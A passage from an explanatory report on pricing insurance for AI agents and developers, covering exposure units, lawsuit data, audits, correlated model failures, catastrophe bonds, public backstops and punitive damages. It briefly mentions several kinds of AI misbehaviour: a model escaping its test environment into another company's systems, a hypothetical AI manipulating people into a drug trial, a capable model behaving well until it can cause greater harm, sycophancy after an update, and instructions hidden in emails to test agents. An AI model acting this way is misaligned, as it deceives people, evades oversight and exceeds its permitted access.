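| No record | 0% | 2.00% | $17,100 |
| 3 clean agent-years | 2% | 1.96% | $16,900 |
| 50 clean agent-years | 25% | 1.50% | $13,600 |
| The same 50, at half weight after a new model | 14% | 1.71% | $15,100 |

A small business with one agent will therefore pay close to the average for its class however well it behaves, unless the insurer has other evidence that it is safe. Insurers also have to guess *k* at first, because they can't measure how much deployers differ until they have claims from many of them.

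### What to count

The insurer also has to choose a unit of exposure, the quantity it multiplies by its rate to calculate the premium. For example, two wholesalers might have the same revenue, but one uses its agent for many small orders of up to $500 each and the other for a few large orders of up to $500,000 each.

| Unit | First wholesaler | Second wholesaler | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million | $20 million | Ignores what the agent does |
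| Tasks given to the agent | 250 | 50 | A task can involve four orders or 40 |
| Transactions | 10,000 | 200 | A $500 order counts as much as a $500,000 one |
| Most the agent may commit in a year | $5 million | $100 million | Too high if the agent rarely spends up to its cap |

A premium based on revenue would be the same for both. One based on the number of transactions would be 50 times as high for the first as for the second, and one based on the value the agent may commit would be 20 times as high for the second as for the first. The value the agent may commit suits the ordering agents best, because most of their losses are bad purchases. It would fail for the stroke patient's hospital, where the agent caused $5 million of harm by cancelling a cheap order. That hospital's insurer would do better to count the orders for essential drugs that the agent can change. Revenue remains attractive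 mainly because an insurer can check it in the accounts.

Ge and Zhu measure medical AI's exposure by the number of patients it reaches. In research they cite, an AI system took an average of 0.744 minutes to read a CT scan, and a doctor took 3.623 minutes. One machine can therefore reach nearly five times as many patients as one doctor in the same period. An insurer that charged the same for each machine as for each doctor would lose money unless the machine made far fewer mistakes per patient.

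A deployer can't know in January how many orders its agent will place by December. The insurer could charge a provisional premium and adjust it at the end of the year to match the actual number, as insurers of workplace injuries do with payrolls, but it would need reliable logs of the orders. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a San Francisco startup, Harbor, that wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Monitoring on that scale would give Harbor a good measure of exposure. Its money is the weaker part of the plan, since 20 losses of $500,000 would use up the $10 million it has just raised.

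Insurance for driverless cars is much easier to price. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes both the miles its cars drive and the crashes they have, and insurers can compare these with human drivers' claims. If a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 100 injury claims averaging $80,000, the expected loss is 8 cents a mile, and luck alone would rarely move the number of claims by more than about 20 per cent either way. After a software update, a fleet that size would produce useful new evidence within weeks. Miles in different cities aren't identical, but they differ much less than an order for printer paper differs from an order for a blood thinner.

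### Incidents and lawsuits

An insurer without claims data might turn to public records of AI harm. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports on a September 2026 study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. The study found that 599 of 713 public incidents involving generative AI (84 per cent) concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and that 150 of 249 lawsuits (60 per cent) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

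Neither set has much to do with an agent that orders the wrong goods. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, observes that deployers rarely appear in the data, but this doesn't show that they are safe. A company that loses $500,000 to a bad order has good reason to keep quiet, whereas a fake video of a politician is public by nature. Lawsuits depend on whether someone has a good legal claim and a defendant worth suing, and many are filed years after the harm.

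The mix of lawsuits also depends on who counts them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), copyright made up only 11.2 per cent of them and patents 11.9 per cent. Together, these are still well below the 60 per cent in the RAND study. The longer list probably uses a broader definition of an AI lawsuit. Testudo sells AI cover, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies face many kinds of claim, though its count may still be right.

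Both records also lack a measure of exposure, and an insurer has to divide losses by exposure to set a rate. Gallagher Re found that yearly growth in filings rose from 59 per cent in 2023–24 to 137 per cent in 2024–25. If the number of companies using AI grew as quickly, the risk per company did not change. Nobody has published the number of agent-years behind these lawsuits.

The records are more useful as a checklist of causes. Romanosky and Robinson sort them into model error, security weaknesses, violations of privacy or copyright, violations of civil and personal rights, fraud by malicious users, and misconduct by managers. An insurer could estimate each one separately for a given customer. For the ordering agent, model error would matter most, followed by security weaknesses that let a criminal redirect payments.

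### Tests and audits

Insurers that sell AI cover say they can replace claims data with technical evaluation. Armilla examines a system's architecture, training data, use and controls, and follows trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts. It objects that past claims are backward-looking, which is a fair criticism when the technology changes every few months. But insurers also need claims to learn whether their evaluations predict losses. Until Armilla has more claims, neither it nor its customers can know whether its prices are right.

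Getting from a test result to a premium takes several steps. Suppose an auditor runs a wholesaler's agent on 10,000 simulated orders and finds ten bad ones, a rate of 1 in 1,000. The wholesaler places 5,000 orders a year, so the insurer expects five bad orders. If staff catch 98 per cent of those, and one in five of the rest causes a $500,000 loss, the chance of a loss is about 2 per cent a year.

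The auditor measured only the error rate, and not very precisely, since ten errors in one test could easily have been six or 15. The other numbers are assumptions about people and money. If staff under pressure catch only 90 per cent of bad orders, the expected loss is $50,000 a year instead of $10,000. An insurer might learn more by planting a few fake bad orders and seeing whether staff stop them than by running another 10,000 simulations.

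Auditors also test agents by attacking them, for example by hiding instructions in a supplier's email. These attacks can expose a weak safeguard before a criminal finds it. Passing such a test is less informative than failing it, because a vendor can train its agent to resist the auditor's known tricks, and real attackers will try others.

Performance guarantees, like the one Munich Re sells, give insurers real results instead of simulated ones. An agent may handle thousands of orders in a few months, so insurers can soon estimate its error rate. Using that rate to price liability cover is risky because an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its predecessor could still cause larger losses if the remaining mistakes are the ones staff find hardest to notice.

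### Scenarios and expert estimates

For large accidents, insurers have to imagine the event, then estimate its cost and likelihood. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports on four scenarios from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach involving AI, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. AXA XL says the scenarios would involve different policies, but doesn't say which. An insurer would need to work out which policies apply before it could add up its own losses.

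In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls on the US government to organise such an exercise for the most severe AI risks. He points out that the government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years. The history of terrorism cover supports him. Before September 2001, as Trout describes, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. A scenario exercise might not have produced the right price, but it would at least have made insurers consider whether to charge for terrorism cover.

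Estimates from scenarios are easy to misuse because they can measure different losses. Trout lists several for a catastrophic cyber event in the United States. One from 2019 puts insured losses at $23.8 billion, and one from 2023 puts them at $30 billion for an event expected once in 250 years. Another from 2023 gives $1.1 trillion, but it counts all economic losses over five years, insured or not. An insurer that used the last figure to price its policies would be wrong by a factor of about 40. Trout thinks such estimates may really differ by no more than tenfold once their definitions match, but a tenfold difference would still turn a $17,100 premium into one of $171,000.

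The chance of the event is harder to estimate than its cost, and the estimate usually comes from experts. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent. The geometric average, which forecasters sometimes prefer because it treats the two estimates as equally far from the middle, is 1 per cent. If the insurer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the ordinary average, because that gives the expected loss. The higher estimate then determines nearly the whole premium, so choosing which experts to ask matters more than any later calculation.

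### What existing prices imply

Trout gives typical yearly prices as a share of the policy limit.

| Cover | Price as a share of the limit | Price per $1 million of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $500–$5,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3–3% | $3,000–$30,000 |
| Catastrophic AI accidents (estimate) | 6–10% | $60,000–$100,000 |

The ordering deployer's 1.7 per cent is in the middle of the range for technology errors and omissions. Cyber prices can be about ten times higher than shown for very large and complex customers. The AI figures are much less reliable than the others because they are guesses about what insurers would charge. Trout obtained them by talking to insurers about a hypothetical law that would make leading developers buy up to a few hundred million dollars of cover. He expects that insurers would probably not offer cover much above $500 million.

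An insurer that charges 10 per cent of the limit may expect a catastrophe less often than once every ten years, but an outsider can't tell from the price alone how often. On a $300 million policy the premium would be $30 million, of which $21 million, or 7 per cent of the limit, remains after 30 per cent for expenses and profit. If every accident used up the whole limit and the insurer charged nothing for uncertainty, it would break even at a yearly chance of 7 per cent, or 1 in 14. If it charged for uncertainty in the same proportion as in the ordering example, the implied chance would be 5.8 per cent, or 1 in 17. If it doubled its best estimate to be safe, that estimate would be 3.5 per cent, or 1 in 29. All three chances are alarming for a catastrophe, but the highest is twice the lowest.

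Comparing percentages across policies of different sizes can also mislead, because small losses are more common than large ones and each additional million of cover is less likely to pay out. In the cyber filing with a price of $7,000 for the first $1 million of cover, the price was 0.7 per cent of the limit, but for $10 million it was about 0.34 per cent. Prices of 6 to 10 per cent on limits in the hundreds of millions are therefore even further from ordinary prices than they appear in the table.

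### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the best-known case in which insurers priced a rare disaster with almost no loss history. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers were acting as if a reactor would suffer serious core damage about once in 400 years of operation. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events produced an estimate closer to the insurers' figure.

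Wood's article shows how the calculation works. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant, six years before its accident. Insurers were charging $32,500 for the first $1 million of liability cover on a typical reactor. The price of each further million fell until cover reached $40 million, then stayed at $1,000 per million up to the $95 million limit. Expenses took 42 per cent of premiums, leaving $580 of each $1,000 for losses. Dividing $580 by $1 million gives a yearly chance of loss of about 1 in 1,700. The same method gives 1 in 53 for the first $1 million.

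| Event | Chance per reactor-year implied by premiums | Reactor Safety Study |
|---|---|---|
| Serious core damage | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $25 million of damage outside the plant | 1 in 1,060 | 1 in 33,000 |

The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, after about 500 reactor-years of US experience, and insurers settled the resulting claims for $25 million. Wood calculates that the chance of such an accident so soon was only 1.5 per cent if the official estimate was right, but about 38 per cent if the estimate implied by premiums was right. One accident is enough to make the official estimate implausible, but it can't establish that insurers were right. Wood notes that on this evidence even they were too optimistic by a factor of two.

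Wood also explains why the official estimate was probably too low. The estimate came from listing the events that could start an accident and following each through to its possible outcomes. Nobody can be sure such a list is complete, and every omission lowers the total. An AI premium built up from scenarios will have the same bias.

It is less clear that the insurers had any special insight. Their premiums can be read as estimates of risk only if they made no unusual profits and charged nothing for uncertainty. The first assumption is doubtful because the insurers worked through pools that could have kept prices high, and the second is almost certainly false. Larger accidents should be rarer, yet the price per million of coverage stayed the same from $40 million to $95 million. The manager of the pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. The 1 in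 1,700 figure may therefore reflect the least that insurers would accept for any risk, and their real estimate could have been much lower.

Trout's comparison holds up reasonably well against this objection. If half of the money available for losses was a charge for uncertainty, the insurers' true estimate of core damage was 1 in 800 rather than 1 in 400. Even if nine-tenths of it was, their estimate was 1 in 4,000, still five times the official figure. The precedent therefore supports the claim that people who lose money when they are wrong may be more realistic about a new technology than its official assessors. It doesn't help with accidents larger than the policy limit. Insurers refused to sell more than $95 million of cover, and Wood points out that this could mean they thought a larger accident was likely, or only that they couldn't spread the risk.

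### The nine criteria for insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner proposed in the 1980s. The last two columns of the table show roughly how these criteria apply to the ordering agents, with any loss capped at $500,000, and to an AI developer that might cause a catastrophe.

| Criterion | What it requires | Ordering agents | Developer catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
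| Randomness | Losses are accidental and mostly independent | Mostly met | Doubtful |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Met | Not met |
| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate and predictable | Met | Not met |
| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to estimate a rate | Soon met | Not met |
| Information | The insurer can see how risky and careful a customer is | Doubtful | Doubtful |
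| Premium | The price covers the risk and buyers can afford it | Met | Doubtful |
| Cover limits | Buyers find the limits acceptable | Met | Not met |
| Public policy | Cover does not conflict with society's values | Met | Doubtful |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | Met | Mostly met |

According to CSIS, generative AI as a whole failed three criteria in the Geneva Association's 2025 assessment: maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information. CSIS is inconsistent about the other six. Its summary lists five as under strain, which would leave one satisfied, but its main findings list all six as at risk.

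The criteria don't add up to a score, so the exact count isn't decisive. The risk of a loss that would bankrupt the insurer may rule out cover by itself, while several weaker problems may only raise the price. Trout adds that insurability is highly subjective and depends on how much risk insurers want to take. Generative AI is also too broad a category to be judged insurable or uninsurable as a whole. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, associate it with cybersecurity, ethical, legal and reputational risks, and an insurer could reasonably cover some of these and refuse others.

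CSIS says three criteria are not met. A spending cap can set the maximum loss for an ordering agent, and logs can help provide information. Selling the cover would itself meet the third criterion, because 1,000 policies should produce about 20 claims a year.

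## What if one model fails for thousands of policyholders at once?

The forecast of about 20 claims a year from 1,000 ordering agents assumes that different deployers' bad orders are unrelated. Insurance depends on losses being mostly independent, so that bad luck at one policyholder is usually offset by good luck at another. The insurer can then predict its yearly total much better than a deployer can predict its own losses. But if all 1,000 deployers run the same model, one flaw could make every agent place a bad order in the same week.

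### The price of a shared failure

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers of the same model, each with a 2 per cent chance per year of losing $500,000. If the losses are independent, the yearly total averages $10 million, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year is from the average) of about $2.2 million. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that the model fails for all 1,000 at once, costing $500 million, the average rises to $15 million, but the standard deviation rises to about $50 million.

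European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. The table assumes investors want 8 per cent a year for putting this capital at risk, and it leaves out the insurer's expenses. The last column shows the deployers split equally among three models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing.

| | No shared failure | One shared model | Three models |
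|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly losses | $10 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Standard deviation | $2.2 million | $50 million | $29 million |
| Losses in a 1-in-200 year | $16 million | $510 million | $179 million |
| Capital needed beyond average losses | $6 million | $495 million | $164 million |
| Premium per deployer | $10,500 | $54,600 | $28,100 |

With one shared model, expected losses rise by half but the premium rises fivefold. Nearly three-quarters of the premium pays for capital that the insurer almost never uses.

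Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 deployers and no shared failure, the standard deviation of losses falls from 22 per cent of the average to 7 per cent. With one shared model, it stays at about 3.3 times the average however many policies the insurer sells. An insurer that also covers an unrelated risk, such as earthquakes, can use much of the same capital for both, because the two disasters are unlikely to happen in the same year. It could then charge well below $54,600.

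The 1 per cent chance is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. An insurer that put the chance at 1 in 250 could meet the 1-in-200 standard with less than $20 million, because the standard doesn't require capital for events rarer than 1 in 200. The insurer would look sound until the model failed, and then it could pay each deployer only a few cents on the dollar. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* warns that broad promises of compensation can fail in this way, just when many people need the money.

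### How AI losses could be shared

A faulty update is the simplest way for one mistake to reach many deployers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more agreeable. OpenAI reversed it a week later, after many users found the model sycophantic. A similar change could make an ordering agent too likely to accept a supplier's sales pitch.

According to the report, two things should limit such failures: each provider sells several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well in an outage because everyone notices that the model has stopped, but it is much less useful when the model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers.

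An exploitable flaw can also affect every customer of one product. Researchers found one that could have leaked customer data from all agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, security researchers found most known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them on a large scale. The loss would therefore depend on how quickly vendors fix a flaw once criminals learn of it.

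A court ruling could raise losses for customers of every model at once, so an insurer could not protect itself by spreading its customers across several models. If an appeals court decided that companies are liable for their agents' mistakes as they are for their employees', victims could win cases they would now lose. Insurers with occurrence policies could also owe more for accidents from earlier years, when they had charged less. The US liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of unexpected changes in legal doctrine. A ruling would probably cost less in one year than a model failure, since it causes no new accidents. If it doubled the number of successful claims against the 1,000 deployers, average losses would rise from $10 million to $20 million.

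### How many policyholders depend on the same model?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and three cloud companies supply about 60 per cent of the computing that agents use. Customers of one provider use different models, give them different permissions and check their work differently, so these shares don't measure how many deployers could fail together. The risk of simultaneous failure is greatest when many firms use the same model for the same task with the same vendor's settings.

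Insurers mostly can't tell which policyholders a model's failure would affect. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, points out that a scan from outside may show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. Insurers can ask in a questionnaire, but the answers soon go out of date, and a deployer may not know which model its vendor uses.

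The same failure could also affect insurers. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that if several insurers use one model to interpret claim documents and it becomes unavailable, payments could stall at all of them. Buying from several vendors doesn't remove this risk if their products share an underlying model.

Published scenarios describe shared failures better than they price them. Laux and colleagues sort AI catastrophes into six families: legal exposure from a model's design, bad information, bad decisions, physical harm, attacks that use or exploit AI, and failures in the AI supply chain. Supply chain failures include a poisoned model, a faulty connector and the sudden withdrawal of a model. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, was on sale for three days in June 2026, then went offline for several weeks during negotiations with the US government. The framework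 gives no loss estimates, so an insurer could use it to find gaps in its policies but not to set a premium.

The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) lists scenarios by type of insurance, including an AI-controlled water system that contaminates drinking water and an airport system whose failure delays flights. It also asked underwriters to rate a set of scenarios, assuming that policies covered the losses. They rated the overall impact of a product recall as "minimal" but saw considerable potential for losses in professional services, where many policyholders use language models. Reinsurers and their brokers sound more worried. Gallagher Re warns that AI model failures could spread across industries and countries faster than traditional catastrophes (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup,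 Lockton Re warns* describes similar concerns about shared models.

The largest published figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which describes a hypothetical AI disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage. The cost to the US economy could reach several trillion dollars over five years if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses stopped using AI. Rosanes notes that this is a scenario rather than a forecast, and that some in the industry think the report's warnings may be overstated.

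### How insurers limit the damage

The simplest defence is to sell less cover for any one model. If the insurer accepted only 200 deployers that use the same model, a shared failure would cost it at most $100 million. It could instead cover all 1,000 and write into each policy that it will pay no more than $100 million in total for one model failure. Each deployer would then receive $100,000 of its $500,000 loss. Both methods require the insurer to know which model each customer uses. The second also needs a clear definition of a single failure, because two bad orders a month apart might come from one flaw or from two.

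An insurer can also exclude shared failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends this for risks that insurers cannot yet carry, such as losses caused by a model provider's failure. The ordering agents would then be cheap to insure, but deployers would have no cover for the losses they are least able to prevent. The exclusion would also be hard to enforce, because the insurer would have to show that the model was at fault rather than the deployer's instructions. By the report's own account, this is practically impossible without detailed logs.

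Reinsurance moves part of the loss to companies with more capital and a wider mix of risks. Reinsurers already cover hurricanes, which hit thousands of insured houses at once. CSIS therefore goes too far when it argues that reinsurance doesn't work for shared models because a pool of 1,000 deployers behaves like one large policyholder. Reinsurers can cover hurricanes because they have long weather records and because a storm in Florida does not damage houses in Japan. They have no such records for model failures, and one failure can affect deployers in many countries at once, so they will probably offer less cover and charge more for it.

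Insurers that have paid deployers can try to recover the money from the developer. They normally have no greater rights than their policyholders, whose contracts with the developer often limit recovery to a year's fees. If each of the 1,000 deployers paid $30,000 a year, their insurers could recover at most $30 million of the $500 million under such a limit. If the failure had injured strangers instead, the developer might owe the full amount, because strangers are not bound by these contracts.

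If the deployers' insurers recover their payouts from the developer, 1,000 moderate claims become one very large claim. This doesn't spread the loss any further. The $300 million of insurance that OpenAI reportedly bought would not fully cover a $500 million claim. A company that reinsured both the deployers' insurers and the developer's insurer might have to pay whichever side won.

### Where private cover runs out

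Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies combine several policies. US property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital, but that money also has to back every other policy they sell. Trout roughly estimates the combined limits of those policies at $30 trillion to $45 trillion.

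Trout's $20 billion limit is the most that insurers have provided for risks they know well, and nobody offers anything close to it for AI. It would cover losses of $500,000 each at 40,000 deployers, but only a fifth of the $100 billion scenario. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also uses the direct health-related losses from COVID-19, which exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone, as a guide to what an AI-enabled biological attack might cost. Ten trillion dollars is 500 times Trout's limit and about nine times the surplus of the whole US insurance industry.

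A developer's own assets can cover some of the losses that insurance does not. Trout thinks Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each survive a $20 billion judgment because each has hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, but smaller developers could not.

### Catastrophe bonds

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose raising more money from outside the insurance industry. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) adapts the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly fee, called the coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose whatever was released. Otherwise they would get their money back when the bond ended.

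Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money each year and would want four to six times that amount on top, so the coupon would be 10 to 14 per cent. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide between $350 million and $500 million. They expect that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

This is expensive compared with the 6 to 10 per cent of the limit that Trout thinks insurers would charge for catastrophic AI accidents. A bond has to hold a dollar for every dollar of cover, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies. That helps explain why catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

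The choice of trigger determines how quickly victims are paid and whether the right events count.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Links payment to proven liability | Can take years |
| A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to a set amount of resources | Fast | May pay when little harm occurs, or miss a disaster of another kind |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No need to decide which developer was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

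The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to choose a measurable event. A bond that paid whenever a model escaped its test environment and entered another company's systems would have paid out, although the known damage was small. As a compromise, Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow after such an event until a court confirms who is liable. That would guarantee that money was available, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

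Hedge funds and specialist catastrophe funds would be the likely buyers of an AI catastrophe bond. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. An AI disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices, so investors would lose money on the bond just as their other holdings lost value. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Some could, but the cost of those bets would reduce their return on the bond, so they might demand a higher coupon.

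Bond investors would also lack a good record of AI catastrophes to work from, which is the problem that keeps insurers away. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that someone would still have to make a costly assessment of each developer. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the contract.

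### A public backstop

Governments have stepped in before when insurers stopped covering a catastrophe. After the attacks of September 2001, some airlines and builders could not operate because their contracts or loans required terrorism cover they could no longer buy. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from certified terrorist attacks. The Act can cover a cyberattack if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, but a developer's faulty update would not qualify.

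Under the Act's 2019 renewal, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the lines the scheme covers. Once the industry's losses exceed $200 million, the government pays 80 per cent of the rest. The scheme covers at most $100 billion in losses a year. Suppose a similar scheme covered AI, and the insurer of the 1,000 deployers had $400 million in relevant premiums. If a shared failure caused $500 million in losses, the insurer would pay the first $80 million and a fifth of the remaining $420 million, for a total of $164 million. The government would pay the other $336 million.

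The government charges nothing for this protection in advance, although it can recover money afterwards through surcharges on commercial policyholders. Free cover gives the insurer less reason to prevent losses. Suppose better testing of updates would cost $1 million a year and halve the 1 per cent chance of a shared failure. The testing would reduce expected losses by $2.5 million a year, but the insurer would save only about $0.8 million of that, so it would not pay for the testing. Surcharges don't correct this, because careful and careless policyholders pay them alike. The problem is worse for AI than for terrorism, because a developer can test its updates, while insurers and their customers can do little to stop a terrorist attack.

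The government could give the insurer a reason to fund the testing again by charging for the cover. At a 1 per cent chance, the government's share has an expected cost of about $3.4 million a year. It could charge that amount and halve the price when the testing was in place. Trout has proposed premiums of this kind for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. Britain's Pool Re, a mutual set up in 1993 to reinsure terrorism losses, already charges its members and pays the Treasury for a guarantee. But a government would find the chance of an AI disaster as hard to estimate as insurers do, and developers would lobby for a low price.

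CSIS prefers that government money pay out only after private insurance and an industry-funded pool run out, as in the United States' system for nuclear accidents. The pool could hold tens of billions of dollars, so developers would lose a great deal before taxpayers lost anything. CSIS adds that if optimists about AI insurance are right, the government backstop will cost nothing because it will never pay out. This overlooks that free protection can make developers less careful, and so make a disaster more likely, even in years when nobody claims on it.

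Governments usually help after a disaster even without a formal backstop. A developer that expects a free rescue has less reason to prevent the disaster, an effect economists call charity hazard. A formal backstop that charges for coverage could therefore encourage more care than having no backstop.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Bonds and backstops provide money after a disaster, while punitive damages for near misses would make developers pay for the risk before one happens. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into joining when it struggles to recruit them honestly. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a system willing to deceive people could have done something far worse.

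Whether this works depends on how often near misses happen. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times the most that a developer could insure. If that maximum is Trout's $20 billion, the limit would be $20 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would be $200 billion, which is enough for the $100 billion scenario but not for a pandemic.

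The Supreme Court's tenfold guideline makes a $20 billion award for a near miss very unlikely, because an award that large would normally require more than $2 billion in ordinary damages. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, some scholars would instead limit or ban punitive damages to make liability easier to insure. Insurers have good reason to dislike awards that depend on a court's estimate of a disaster that never happened. But several states, including California and New York, already forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. In those states, the developer would have to pay the award itself, which would give it a stronger reason to take care.

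A court also can't award punitive damages unless someone sues and wins. The break-ins of 2026 were the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face said it didn't want to sue, and the group that did sue OpenAI asked for no damages. So far the developers have paid no court-ordered damages for these near misses.

Some dangerous systems may give no warning. Weil accepts that a more capable model might behave well until it had a chance to cause much greater harm, so there would be no smaller accident to punish first. If near misses prove rare, he would consider requiring a regulator to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new medicines.

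## Can premiums give developers a reason to be safer?

Courts can award punitive damages only after an accident, but an insurer can charge a developer for risk every year before one happens. If the premium fell as the developer became safer, the developer would have a reason to improve. But liability already gives the developer a reason to be careful, and insurance weakens it. Adding insurance to liability therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this moral hazard.

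The same policy can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent small accidents and strengthen its incentive to prevent large ones. The developer discussed earlier, with $1 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, gains only $0.5 million a year from halving that chance. A $300 million policy doesn't weaken this incentive, because the disaster would still bankrupt the developer. If the insurer cuts the premium in line with the risk, the developer saves another $0.15 million a year. With a $5 billion limit, the premium saving would be $2.5 million.

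The developer could pay for a $200 million accident itself, so liability already gives it good reason to take care. Insurance removes that incentive, and even a premium that tracked the risk perfectly would only restore it. Policies with low limits and fixed premiums, which are common in new markets, therefore make moderate accidents more likely and do nothing to prevent disasters.

### The case for insurers as regulators

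Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for regulation by insurance in 2012 and condensed it in *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* for the Cato Institute. They argue that insurers often have better information about risk than regulators or courts, and stronger reasons to use it. While a regulator has to decide whether every company must adopt a precaution, an insurer can offer a discount for it, so companies that can adopt it cheaply will and the others will pay more. Insurers also see far more accidents than any one policyholder, so they can advise on which precautions are worth the money. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings, and pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills.

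Ben-Shahar and Logue also point to evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's injury record, especially at larger firms. A large firm's premium depends more on its own record, so the firm gains more from improving that record.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think this case is too optimistic. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but think most of that effort only limits the extra harm that insurance itself causes. If insurance leads to ten extra accidents and the insurer's inspections prevent six, there are still four more accidents than there would have been without insurance. Trout lists failures that sceptics cite, including insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging policyholders to tick boxes or hide information.

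Supporters often rely on long historical trends, which are weak evidence. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says car insurers contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, and workers' compensation insurers helped halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Better roads, medicine and machinery must have contributed too. Insurers founded their crash-safety institute only in 1959, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC co-founders Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, so the institute can't explain the first half of the fall in road deaths. Studies that compare similar groups under different insurance arrangements provide stronger evidence.

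### Fuel tanks, drivers and factories

The clearest success is in insurance for underground fuel tanks. US rules from 1988 required petrol stations to show they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered every station for the same small fee, however old its tanks were. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 stations there had to buy private insurance. One large insurer later charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

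Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
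| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were forcing stations to replace or upgrade old tanks. But if Michigan's leak rate had fallen only as much as Illinois's, the state would have had about 3,200 more leaks over eight years, which would have cost roughly $400 million to clean up. Stations closed at almost the same rate in both states, so closures don't explain the difference. The premiums made better equipment pay for itself, since a double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, at present value.

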